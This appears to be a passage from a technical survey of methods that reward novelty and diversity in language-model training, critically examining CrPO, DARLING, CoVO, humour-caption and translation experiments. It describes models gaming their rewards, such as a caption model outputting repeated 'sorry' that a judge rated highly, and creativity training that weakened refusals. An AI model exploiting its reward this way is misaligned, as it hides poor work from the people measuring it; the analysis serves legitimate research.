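Subtracting the minimum and multiplying by a constant would do this. In the earlier example of four poems, the three river poems would get weights of 0.62, 0.22 and 0, and the thief poem would get 3.2. The model would learn almost nothing from the third river poem as a preferred answer, even if readers loved it. The weights also depend only on how the poems in a set compare with each other. If the set contained only the three river poems, two of them would get a weight of 1.5 and the middle one would get 0, although all three are nearly the same.

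The data came from a Reddit forum where many people write stories for the same prompt, and readers' upvotes determined which story in a pair was preferred. Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on these pairs, weighting them by meaning, writing style or both. Each kind of weight increased the matching kind of diversity, usually with little loss in the quality predicted by a model trained on the upvotes. The best Llama model's stories were about as varied in meaning as the human ones. However, the researchers measured diversity with the same two embedding models they had used to compute the weights.

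Their human test doesn't have this problem. Five of the researchers compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them.

| Diversified DPO compared with | Has the best story | More diverse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Ordinary DPO on the same data | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

Only the comparison with ordinary DPO isolates the effect of the weights. In that comparison, the difference in quality could be due to chance. The difference in diversity was statistically significant, but the judges barely agreed about which sets were more diverse, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Much of the advantage over GPT-4o probably came from the data, since ordinary DPO on the Reddit stories also produced more varied writing than GPT-4o, even when the researchers prompted GPT-4o to differ from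 its earlier answers.

When Chung and colleagues limited the data to four stories per prompt, quality fell. They suspected that the zero weights were the cause, since these remove a larger share of the pairs when each prompt has few stories. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to the level of ordinary DPO but lost some of the added diversity. On limited versions of the data, DivPO produced less diverse stories than their method, though often of slightly higher quality, probably because it starts by selecting the best and worst stories.

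They had also run pilot experiments with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method that rewards the policy for text it generates during training, but these did not work on the story data. The researchers point out that a robust reward model for creative writing is hard to build, which is a good reason to prefer fixed preference pairs.

### The four scores in CrPO

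Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weight from diversity alone to four scores. Their method, CrPO, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CrPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[(\lambda_q\gamma_w + \lambda_s\xi_w + \lambda_n\nu_w + \lambda_d\delta_w)\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\right]$$

where the four $\lambda$ values set how much each score counts. All four scores describe the preferred answer. The novelty score uses divergent semantic integration (DSI), the average distance between the words of a text.

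| Score | How it is calculated | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity, $\delta_w$ | Mean distance from the other preferred answers to the prompt | The embedding model jina-embeddings-v3 |
| Novelty, $\nu_w$ | Absolute difference between the answer's DSI and that of all the preferred answers to the prompt | The same embedding model |
| Surprise, $\xi_w$ | Perplexity of the answer given the prompt | Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned |
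| Quality, $\gamma_w$ | Score from a reward model | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B-v0.2 |

The scores have very different ranges, so Ismayilzada and colleagues scale each one to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. With $\lambda_d = 1$ and the others at 0, the loss has the same form as diversified DPO, so they did not test diversified DPO separately. But the two losses scale their weights differently, so this omission is not fully justified. They also left out DivPO on the grounds that diversified DPO had already beaten it. That comparison used Reddit stories, so it does not fully justify the omission either.

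The absolute value in the novelty formula is a serious flaw. Suppose the preferred answers to a prompt have a DSI of 0.50. An answer that connects distant ideas and has a DSI of 0.58 gets a novelty score of 0.08, but so does a repetitive answer with a DSI of 0.42. An original idea expressed in words with an average spread scores 0, so a model trained on novelty alone ignores that pair. Setting negative differences to zero would at least stop the formula from rewarding repetitive answers.

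Like Johnson and colleagues' equation, the printed formula for DSI mistakenly divides by the number of words instead of the number of word pairs. Under this formula, a text of $n$ different words with an average distance of 0.5 would have a DSI of $0.5(n-1)$, which is 4.5 for ten words and 9.5 for twenty. Novelty would then mostly measure how far an answer's length is from the norm. The average novelty scores in the published plots are about 0.05 to 0.10, which suggests that the code divides by the number of pairs.

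Even with that correction, the human validation of DSI doesn't apply directly to CrPO, because Johnson and colleagues used particular layers of BERT and CrPO uses a different embedding model.

The surprise formula is

$$\xi_w = 2^{-\log P(y_w \mid x)}$$

with no division by length, in both Ismayilzada and colleagues' preprint and the published version. They call the result perplexity, but perplexity requires an average over tokens. For an answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, the printed formula gives $10^{20}$ (with logarithms to base 2), while the perplexity is 10. The plotted averages lie between about 50 and 250, so the code almost certainly averages over tokens.

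Perplexity is still poorly suited to a score between 0 and 1. If the scaling uses the highest and lowest values, one answer with a perplexity of 5,000 would push an answer with a perplexity of 50 down to about 0.01. People typed these answers, and typing errors can produce such high values. One highly rated answer in the dataset describes 3D printing as an "innivating" way to build houses, and the misspelling probably raises its perplexity under Gemma. Using average surprisal instead would reduce the influence of such outliers.

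### Data and training

The researchers built a dataset called MuCE from tests that psychologists use to measure creativity, such as thinking of unusual uses for a rope. It has over 200,000 human responses, each rated for creativity by at least two people. About 43% of the data had never been public, so most language models are unlikely to have trained on that part.

To make preference pairs, Ismayilzada and colleagues took the English responses whose raters fully agreed and dropped those rated below 20 on a scale from 10 to 50. They paired responses to the same prompt whose ratings differed by a margin of 5 points and treated the higher-rated one as preferred. Each response appeared in at most ten pairs. The resulting 42,058 pairs covered only 142 prompts, and about a quarter of the pairs came from five prompts that ask for the consequences of an imaginary event.

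The researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate about 5,300 highly rated responses, then trained it for one pass over the preference pairs. They trained a plain DPO model and nine CrPO variants, which used a single score, quality plus one other score, the three scores other than quality, or all four.

### Results on the training metrics

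For the main test, every model wrote 16 answers to each of 14 new prompts. The researchers scored the answers with the same novelty, diversity and surprise formulas they had used for the weights. They measured quality with a new reward model trained on the preference pairs, so "quality" here means a prediction of how human raters would judge the answer's creativity.

The variants trained on novelty, diversity and surprise each did best on their own score, without a large drop in quality, for both base models. This shows that weights on human answers can change what a model writes for new prompts, but not that the answers became more original, because the test has the same flaws as the training signal. If the novelty variant had learned to write more repetitive answers, its novelty score could have gone up.

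Plain DPO already scored higher than GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the three metrics. As with the Reddit stories, training on varied human answers accounts for part of the gain over commercial models.

Adding quality to a variant's weights raised the quality of its outputs but lowered the score the variant was meant to improve. Ismayilzada and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between quality and the other dimensions. Dilution could also explain part of the drop. If two preferred answers have novelty scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first counts nine times as much as the second when weighted by novelty alone. If both also have a quality score of 0.5, the weights become 1.4 and 0.6, and the first counts only 2.3 times as much. Adding any second score unrelated to novelty would have a similar effect.

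The researchers also varied each $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5, with three runs per setting. Raising it to 0.5 produced most of the gain, and larger values added little or made the result slightly worse. Quality did best at 1. They recommend tuning the values for each task and dataset.

The printed loss suggests another explanation for this result. If only one $\lambda$ is above zero, raising it from 0.5 to 2 multiplies the whole loss by four. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient, so it largely cancels a constant factor. We would therefore expect a plateau above 0.5, and the sweep provides little evidence about how strongly to weight novelty. The ratio between two scores still matters, and so does any constant added to every weight. To control the strength of the novelty signal, a builder could use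 a weight of $1 + \lambda_n\nu_w$, which reduces to plain DPO at $\lambda_n = 0$.

Across the sweep, more weight on novelty generally raised surprise, but more weight on surprise seemed to lower novelty. Novelty and diversity tended to rise together. More weight on novelty, surprise or diversity lowered quality somewhat.

### Human judges and NoveltyBench

According to the abstract, the CrPO models beat GPT-4o and other strong models in human evaluations, but the detailed results are much less clear. Fifteen people compared answers from five CrPO variants with those from four other models on a single task, finishing a sentence such as "When I got on the school bus". There were 320 comparisons, or 16 for each pair of models. The table converts the published win rates into wins out of 16.

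| CrPO variant | Against plain DPO | Against GPT-4o | Against the original Llama | Against imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Diversity | 11 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Surprise | 7 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| Novelty, diversity and surprise | 9 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| All four scores | 8 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Total out of 80 | 41 | 37 | 36 | 74 |

Only the variant with novelty, diversity and surprise won more than half its comparisons against every other model. It won 9 of its 16 comparisons with GPT-4o, and a fair coin flipped 16 times lands heads at least that often about 40% of the time. The novelty variant lost to three of the four models. The diversity variant lost 13 of 16 comparisons with the Llama model it was built from.

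All the variants clearly beat the model trained only by imitation, but that gain could come from preference training alone, which plain DPO also includes. The best test of the weights is the comparison with plain DPO, where the variants together won 41 out of 80. If the comparisons were independent, the true win rate could plausibly be from 40% to 62%, but they share four prompts, so the uncertainty is larger. The test doesn't provide evidence that the weights help, though it can't rule out a modest benefit.

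The selection of answers also weakens the test. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt, and Ismayilzada and colleagues showed the judges only the four with the highest combined automatic scores. A random sample would have shown whether a typical answer had become more creative, which is what a user who asks once would notice.

NoveltyBench is a more independent test because its classifier for distinct answers was not used in training. On its 100 hand-written prompts, the CrPO models gave more distinct answers than the commercial models and had the highest scores reported on the benchmark at the time. This is the best evidence that the variety extends beyond the researchers' own metrics and prompts.

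The CrPO models did less well on the benchmark's utility score, where the imitation-only model came first despite giving less varied answers. Utility counts only new answers, so a model with more new answers but a lower total must usually be giving worse ones. The same Skywork reward model supplied both the utility score and CrPO's quality weights, so utility isn't an independent test of the variants that used those weights.

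Answers that score as more distinct on such measures can still be alike in other ways. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even when training used methods meant to preserve diversity. A set of stories could have different characters, settings and plots but all begin with the weather and end hopefully. Embedding distance or a count of different words might not detect this. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplifies implicit preferences in the data, which a diversity weight doesn't remove.

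### Why fixed answers limit gaming

In the Reddit and MuCE experiments, people wrote all the answers in the training pairs, and the program scored them before training, so the policy could not raise its reward by inventing strings of rare words. The weights are also never negative, so they change how much a pair affects training but cannot make the lower-rated answer the preferred one. Even if the surprise score gives a misspelled answer too much weight, the model still learns from an answer that human raters preferred to the alternative.

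A flawed score can still do some harm, because the model may learn whatever the heavily weighted answers have in common. If those answers tend to contain typing errors or disconnected sentences, the model can learn to produce more of them. A builder can check for this before training by reading the few hundred preferred answers with the highest weights.

Offline DivPO offers slightly less protection, because its pairs come from the model's own samples and a reward model rates them. The answers are still fixed, and the builder can read them. This no longer holds when DivPO draws new pairs during training.

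Because the answers are fixed, training can't directly reward an idea missing from the data. The model may still come up with the idea by generalising from other unusual answers, but training can't then reinforce it. Giving the most unusual answer a large weight also doesn't help much if all the answers are ordinary.

The weights also stay fixed as the policy changes, so they keep favouring an idea after it has become common, as a score from a frozen reference model would. Recalculating the weights from fresh samples would fix this, but training would no longer be fully offline.

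### Unsafe responses

Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their CrPO models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that did not ask for them. They report no rates and advise against using the models where safety is critical.

The data may be one cause. MuCE includes tests of malevolent creativity, which ask people for ways to take revenge on someone or sabotage them. In one, a student has copied a classmate's idea for a competition and must stop the classmate from submitting it too. A proposal to ruin the classmate's notebook with water received a high creativity rating, while "I will not do the above" received a low one. Pairing two such responses would train the model directly against refusing. The filter that removed responses rated below 20 may have excluded many refusals, but 424 of the 42,058 preference pairs still came from these tests, as did 82 of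 the examples for imitation.

The weights could make the problem worse. A chat model such as Gemma probably assigns harmful suggestions a low probability, so the surprise score may give them extra weight. In the paper's example completions of "At a sleepover we", the surprise variant suggested that the guests operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland, while plain DPO described guests conducting an experiment on altered states of consciousness. One example per model is weak evidence, and further training on any data can weaken a model's earlier safety training.

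Retraining both plain DPO and CrPO without the 424 pairs and the 82 imitation examples would help separate these causes. If CrPO still gave more unsafe responses than plain DPO, the weights would be the likely reason. Anyone who uses creativity ratings as preferences should in any case remove such prompts before training, because the raters judged how creative a response was, not whether a model should give it.

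## Rewarding novelty in writing tasks that have no right answer

In online training, the policy writes new answers as it learns and a program scores them immediately, so an idea that appears in no dataset can earn a reward the first time the policy writes it. Stories, jokes and advice have no single right answer, so the program also needs a quality score. This score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences, or from a language model acting as judge.

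### From a group of answers to an update

In each GRPO training step, the policy writes a group of answers, often eight, to one prompt. The program gives each answer a quality score $q_i$ and a novelty score $\nu_i$ and combines them into one reward. GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, as described earlier, and uses them to update the policy. A clipping rule limits how far one update can change any token's probability.

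Most builders combine the two scores in one of two ways:

$$r_i = q_i + \lambda\nu_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad r_i = q_i \times \nu_i$$

Suppose a group has four answers to a request for a poem about time. An answer's novelty is the share of the other three that express a different idea from it.

| Answer | Quality | Novelty | Sum, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Sum, $\lambda = 3$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
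| River poem, well written | 0.8 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 2.80 | 0.53 |
| River poem, clumsy | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Thief poem | 0.7 | 1 | 1.20 | 3.70 | 0.70 |
| Random words | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0 |

When novelty has a weight of 0.5, the sum ranks the answers sensibly, but with a weight of 3, it ranks random words above a good river poem. The product gives random words a score of zero, however novel they are.

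Adding the two scores therefore works only if they have similar spreads, and raw scores seldom do. Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, trained a model to write cartoon captions. The reward was the sum of a humour judge's score and CoVO, which combines value with originality. Before this training, CoVO had a standard deviation of 0.63 across captions, compared with 0.20 for the judge's score, so equal weights would have given CoVO about three times the influence. Lange kept a running mean and standard deviation for each score and used them to rescale both to the same spread before adding them.

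Multiplication has a different weakness, which is that it rewards repetition when quality scores are negative. Many reward models learn only which of two answers people prefer, so only the differences between their scores are meaningful, and the zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1 from every quality score in the table leaves the preferences unchanged, but the products become −0.13 and −0.27 for the river poems and −0.30 for the thief poem, which drops from first place to third.

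Adding a constant $c$ to every quality score avoids negative values, but it also adds a novelty bonus with weight $c$, because $(q_i + c)\,\nu_i = q_i\nu_i + c\,\nu_i$. Multiplying quality by novelty therefore removes the need to choose a weight only when quality has a natural zero, as it does when an answer is simply right or wrong.

The two rules also lead to different mixtures of ideas. Imagine a policy that knows only the two metaphors and writes the thief with probability $p$. A thief poem's novelty averages $1-p$ and a river poem's averages $p$. Without a KL penalty, training stops shifting the mixture when both ideas earn the same reward:

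$$\text{product: } p = \frac{q_{\text{thief}}}{q_{\text{thief}} + q_{\text{river}}} \qquad\qquad \text{sum: } p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q_{\text{thief}} - q_{\text{river}}}{2\lambda}$$

If the thief poems have a quality of 0.6 and the river poems 0.8, training on the product settles at 43% thief poems. Training on the sum settles at 30% when $\lambda$ is 0.5, but at zero when $\lambda$ is 0.2 or less. The weaker idea always disappears when the reward is quality alone, and it also disappears under the sum unless the added bonus outweighs the quality gap.

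### DARLING

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Meta developed Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which multiplies a quality reward by a diversity score. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, they tested it on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

A classifier labels which answers in a group are equivalent. An answer's novelty is the share of the others that are not equivalent to it, as in the table above. (The paper's printed definition sets the distance between two answers to 1 when they are equivalent, which is backwards, but its worked example is calculated correctly.) Li and colleagues trained the classifier on the human labels collected for NoveltyBench and extended its input limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

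The training prompts were 10,000 real requests from ChatGPT users. The policy wrote eight answers to each, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored their quality. If all eight answers are equivalent, the formula gives each a novelty of zero and a reward of zero, so the policy learns nothing from them, even if some were better than others. DARLING should therefore be better at preventing collapse than at reversing it on a prompt where the policy already gives the same answer every time.

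In the results below, GPT-4o judged the win rates on AlpacaEval and on ArenaHard's creative prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged EQ-Bench, a creative writing test with chess-style ratings. The last column shows how many of ten answers were distinct on NoveltyBench.

| Model | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
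| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 639 | 4.34 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 59.5% | 724 | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B before training | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO, quality only | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 69.5% | 84.2% | 1,346 | 3.15 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

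Training on quality alone reduced the number of distinct answers from the 8-billion-parameter model by more than half. DARLING kept them all and scored higher on every quality test. The surprise bonus, which rewards answers that are unlikely under the policy's own probabilities, recovered less than half of the lost variety and lowered both win rates.

The change is clearest in the larger model. Before training with DARLING, it answered "Amazon" all four times when asked which shop to try first for a leather wallet. After training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. It also gave several lines of reasons with each of these suggestions, although the user had asked for one suggestion and no thought process.

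Two features of the evaluation favour DARLING. NoveltyBench's classifier and DARLING's were trained on the same human labels, so if both misclassify a certain kind of rewording as a new idea, it can raise both the policy's training reward and its test score. The quality judges are all language models, which were poor at recognising creativity in stories in earlier comparisons with human readers. Having people compare the outputs blind would address both problems.

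The main comparison also changes two things at once, because DARLING drops the division by the standard deviation that the GRPO baseline keeps. An ablation (a test that changes one component at a time) separates their effects for the smaller model.

| Reward | Division by standard deviation | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
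| Quality | no | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × novelty | yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × novelty | no | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

On AlpacaEval, the novelty term adds about 3 points with or without the division, and dropping the division adds another 3 or 4. On ArenaHard, the novelty term adds 8.6 points with the division but only 0.7 without it, and each of those figures has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. Much of the improvement in quality over ordinary GRPO therefore came from dropping the division, which is unrelated to novelty. Dropping the division does not explain the improvement in variety, since quality-only training without it still gave just 2.28 distinct answers.

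Li and colleagues attribute the effect of dividing by the standard deviation to noise in the reward model. When eight answers are about equally good, most of the difference between their scores is error, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes the resulting advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. In mathematics, where the reward was exactly 0 or 1, the division made little difference.

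Li and colleagues also compared multiplication with addition, after standardising both scores. Addition reached 53.2% on AlpacaEval, 69.2% on ArenaHard and 5.23 distinct answers. Multiplication was 2 points ahead on one measure and about level on the other two. Even the 2 points may not be due to multiplication, because standardising the quality score can bring back the division that DARLING otherwise leaves out. They prefer multiplication mainly because it is simpler, and their results don't support a stronger claim for it.

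DARLING also helped on competition mathematics. Compared with using GRPO to reward correctness alone, it raised average pass@1 by 3.5 points and pass@128 by 7.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points.

### Training on the CoVO score alone

Franceschelli and Musolesi used the CoVO score as their only reward, with no reward model or classifier. A frozen copy of the original model calculated the score for each answer. They trained two models for one pass over NoveltyBench's 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, then tested them on its 100 hand-written prompts. The score uses none of the benchmark's labels, so the count of distinct answers is a more independent test of CoVO than of DARLING.

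| Model | Distinct answers | Utility | Estimated quality of each new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | 4.31 | 3.90 | 5.6 to 7.7 |
| CoVO | 8.71 | 3.89 | 4.1 to 4.4 |
| CoVO with KL penalty | 7.13 | 4.88 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 3.62 | 3.51 | 5.7 to 7.8 |
| CoVO | 4.52 | 3.91 | 5.5 to 7.4 |
| CoVO with KL penalty | 4.31 | 3.85 | 5.6 to 7.6 |

The Llama model doubled its number of distinct answers while its utility stayed flat. Utility is a total over all the new answers, so the average new answer must have got worse.

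Because the benchmark gives later answers less weight, dividing utility by the number of distinct answers exaggerates the loss of quality and would suggest that it halved. Utility should instead be divided by the share of the total weight that the distinct answers carry, which depends on their positions in the sequence of ten. The share is largest if all the distinct answers came first. It is smallest if they were spread evenly after the first answer, since a new answer never becomes more likely as independent sampling continues. So 4.31 distinct answers carry between 51% and 69% of the weight, and 8.71 carry between 89% and 96%.

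These shares give the estimates in the last column. On the benchmark's scale of 1 to 10, the quality of the Llama model's average new answer fell by at least a fifth and possibly by almost half. With the KL penalty, quality may not have fallen at all, and the model still gave 65% more distinct answers than before training. For the Qwen model, CoVO modestly increased variety with no clear loss of quality either way.

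CoVO raised diversity even though a score from a frozen model doesn't reward it directly. This is probably because training was short. The originality term rewards every departure from the model's most probable token, which at first spreads probability over many alternatives. A longer run could concentrate probability on whichever alternative scored best.

Training on CoVO made Llama-3-8B worse at following the rules of poetic forms, an effect NoveltyBench does not measure. Franceschelli and Musolesi asked the model for poems in a given style and tone, such as a dark haiku, and checked whether the poems followed the rules of the form. The score for line-level rules fell from 0.360 to 0.080 after training on CoVO alone, but only to 0.300 with the KL penalty. On styles and tones outside the training prompts, the scores were 0.413 before training, 0.240 with CoVO alone and 0.347 with the penalty.

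CoVO's value term may not be strict enough to keep poems in the requested form. It measures how well the scoring model can predict the request from the poem, and a poem can sound like a haiku without having three lines. Tone is easier to predict, and the Llama poems did match the requested tone slightly better after training (0.66, up from 0.63). The Qwen poems matched it less well (0.74, down from 0.82).

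The clearest benefit was less copying. Before training on CoVO, the longest passage that the Llama model reproduced from a collection of public-domain poems was 149 tokens. After training, it was 8 tokens, or 16 with the KL penalty. This is consistent with the very low originality score of the memorised "My Shadow". Franceschelli and Musolesi did not ask people to judge the new poems, and they list a comparison with human judgement as future work.

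### Adding CoVO to a humour judge

Humour looks like a natural use for CoVO, since a good joke is both unexpected and relevant. Lange tested CoVO on the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, for which readers have rated over a million captions. Lange first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the top tenth of the captions, then trained it further with GRPO, using the rescaled sum of CoVO and the humour judge's score as the reward.

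GRPO did not make the captions funnier. In an online study, 46 people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. One came from a person, one from the model trained only by imitation, and one from the model after GRPO. The human captions, drawn from the best tenth for each cartoon, came first in 66% of the 920 rankings, the imitation model's in 19% and the GRPO model's in 15%. People preferred the imitation model's caption to the GRPO model's 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

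One reason is that GRPO had barely changed the model. In a later comparison of five reward combinations, 71% to 74% of the captions were word for word the same as before GRPO. Higher learning rates changed the model more, but it then produced strings such as "sorry" repeated over and over, and the judge rated some of these above real captions. Removing the KL penalty, sampling larger groups and switching to other training algorithms did not help. A dummy reward for captions above a minimum length rose during training, so the optimiser was working.

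The humour judge was a large part of the problem. It picked the funnier of two human captions 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It also chose the models' captions over randomly sampled human ones about 60% of the time, although the people in the study strongly preferred the best human captions. Lange concludes that neither the judge nor CoVO can detect whether a joke resolves the incongruity it sets up. Changing "Florida politics" to "tree politics" in a headline is unexpected, and the judge scored it highly, but it has no second meaning and readers didn't find it funny.

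In a second task, the model replaced one word in a news headline to make it funny. Training on CoVO raised the average surprisal of the replacement words under the frozen reference model from 9.6 to 10.2 nats, but it also made the words less diverse. Unique words fell from 22.6% to 20.8% of all replacements, and the number of headlines in which the model inserted "hair" rose from 82 to 126. "Hair" was improbable in each of these headlines, and the reward did not account for how often the model used it in others.

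The result is weak evidence of how CoVO would perform when combined with a good quality score. Lange similarly argues that CoVO's contribution will remain unknown until someone builds a humour reward that is harder to exploit.

### What a bonus adds to an existing reward

The studies so far mostly compare complete methods. A builder who already has a working quality reward needs to know what changes when a novelty bonus joins it and everything else stays the same. Experiments on translation, role-play and fiction include such a test. (Developers also reward novelty in automated safety testing, so that a program searching for prompts that make a model misbehave doesn't keep finding the same one.)

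In literary translation, Yirmibeşoğlu Balal and Güngör based 20% of the reward on a diversity score, one minus Self-BLEU, which is higher when the translations in a group share fewer word sequences. The rest came from two measures of translation quality and a length penalty. For the control, they replaced the diversity score with a constant zero and kept all the weights. From German to English, the diversity score raised MTLD, a measure of vocabulary variety, from 113.7 to 127.1. BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 28.45 to 27.62, and measures of meaning hardly changed.

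MTLD is the average length of a stretch of text before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. The researchers calculated it on a single translation of each sentence, generated by always taking the most probable next token. So training rewarded differences between several translations of one sentence, but the test measured how rich the vocabulary was across a whole text. Some of the effect evidently carried over, though a reader who asked for five versions of a sentence would want a measure of how much they differ.

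The largest reported gain, in English-to-Turkish translation, is hard to trust. MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, was 202 after GRPO with no diversity reward and 1,086 with one, close to GPT-5.2's 1,168. But when the researchers varied the reward weights, MTLD was 133 at a diversity weight of 0.1, 1,086 at 0.2, 182 or more than 1,000 at 0.3 depending on the other weights, and 958 at 0.6. These jumps suggest MTLD is unstable on this text. A simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total, rose only from 0.434 to 0.457. Each figure comes from one training run, and no human readers compared the translations.

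*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models to answer in character. The quality reward comes from a judge that compares two answers in both orders and discards the pair if the results disagree. The diversity bonus is an answer's embedding distance from the centre of its group, rescaled so that the most distant answer gets 1 and the nearest gets 0. This rescaling can turn trivial differences into large rewards, so the bonus switches off when the distances in a group are nearly equal.

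| Qwen2.5-3B | In-character style | General answer quality | Clusters of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| Preference reward only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| Preference reward and diversity bonus | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Diversity bonus with an ordinary quality score | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

The bonus recovered about 30% of the variety that preference training had removed, but slightly lowered general answer quality. Cao and colleagues regard this trade-off as inherent in open-ended generation. In the last row, an ordinary quality score replaced the pairwise comparisons. The number of clusters rose to more than twice that of the untrained model, and the answers were much less in character. The researchers think the diversity bonus had come to dominate training, which can happen when the two rewards are on different scales.

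The fiction experiment gives the least encouraging result for novelty rewards. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a story-writing model improving for longer before it learned to exploit its judge. A frozen copy of the starting model compares pairs of stories on one criterion, such as plot, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the researchers add another criterion and give it half of the total weight. Professional annotators preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. The trained model also kept 93% of its initial entropy without any novelty reward.

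The researchers then tried two additions. One was the exploration bonus of Tuyls and colleagues, which uses a model's hidden states to find unusual answers. The other was a usefulness reward inspired by Schmidhuber's theory of creativity. GPT-5.2 judged all three tests in the table. The first two columns are win rates against the untrained model, and LechMazur is a score out of 100 for stories that must include a given list of elements.

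| Version | Creative Writing v3 | FictionBench | LechMazur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, no bonus | 69.3% | 73.9% | 80.9 |
| With exploration bonus | 48.9% | 60.0% | 82.2 |
| With exploration and usefulness | 51.1% | 66.0% | 82.3 |
| No bonus, three other orders of criteria | 51.4% to 72.1% | 73.9% to 81.0% | 80.2 to 80.9 |

Motwani and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the additions "sometimes offer strong gains, especially together". The exploration bonus added 1.3 points on LechMazur but lowered the win rates on FictionBench and Creative Writing. Adding the usefulness reward raised those win rates by 6 and 2 points, respectively, but both remained well below those of the version with no bonus.

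The last row of the table shows how much scores vary when only the order of the criteria changes. The Creative Writing win rate moved by about 20 points, so the drop on that test could be partly chance. On FictionBench, both versions with a bonus did worse than the full method with any of the orders tested, which makes real harm more likely. The LechMazur gain is outside the range for different orders, but a simpler version that used pairwise comparisons on all the criteria from the start scored 82.0 without any bonus.

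## Rewarding novelty in problems whose answers can be checked

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests. Novelty has a different purpose in these problems than in stories, because few users want several derivations of the same answer. Variety matters during training, which can only reinforce solutions that the model happens to sample, and an unusual attempt may be the first one that works. In reinforcement learning, trying actions whose value is still unknown is called exploration.

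If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight samples has a 0.8% chance of containing a correct answer. In every other group, all the rewards are zero, so all the advantages are zero and GRPO gets no training signal from the problem. Most evidence on whether novelty bonuses help comes from mathematics, with much less from code.

### How correctness training narrows the search

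Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared the samples drawn during a training run with the same number drawn from the model before training. They counted how many training problems each set had solved at least once. The training run was ahead at first but eventually fell behind. It also produced fewer distinct answers to the problems it had never solved. Those problems give no reward signal, so the loss of variety must have spread from the solved ones.

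Part of the cause is a rank bias in GRPO. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), by Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck, reports that GRPO reinforces correct solutions more when the policy already gives them a high probability. They reproduced the effect with a two-layer network choosing among a fixed set of actions. GRPO raised pass@k for every k on an easy version of the task, but pass@32 fell during training on harder versions.

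At large $k$, GRPO often has a lower pass@k than the untrained model. If adding a novelty bonus raises pass@k above GRPO's, the bonus may therefore only have kept solutions that training would otherwise have lost. A score above the untrained model's at the same $k$ is better evidence of new solutions.

### Rewarding answers the policy finds unlikely

To correct the rank bias when training on computer-checked proofs, He, Fried and Welleck multiply each reward by a factor that is larger for responses that are less likely under the current policy. A wrong proof has a reward of zero, so it earns nothing however unlikely it is. In the toy task, this method evened out the bias and substantially raised pass@32 in the hardest setting, where GRPO fell almost to chance. Each action in that task is a complete answer, so rewording is impossible. The experiment therefore supports the explanation of the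 bias, but it can't show how the reward affects written proofs.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration, add a bonus instead:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right), \qquad B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

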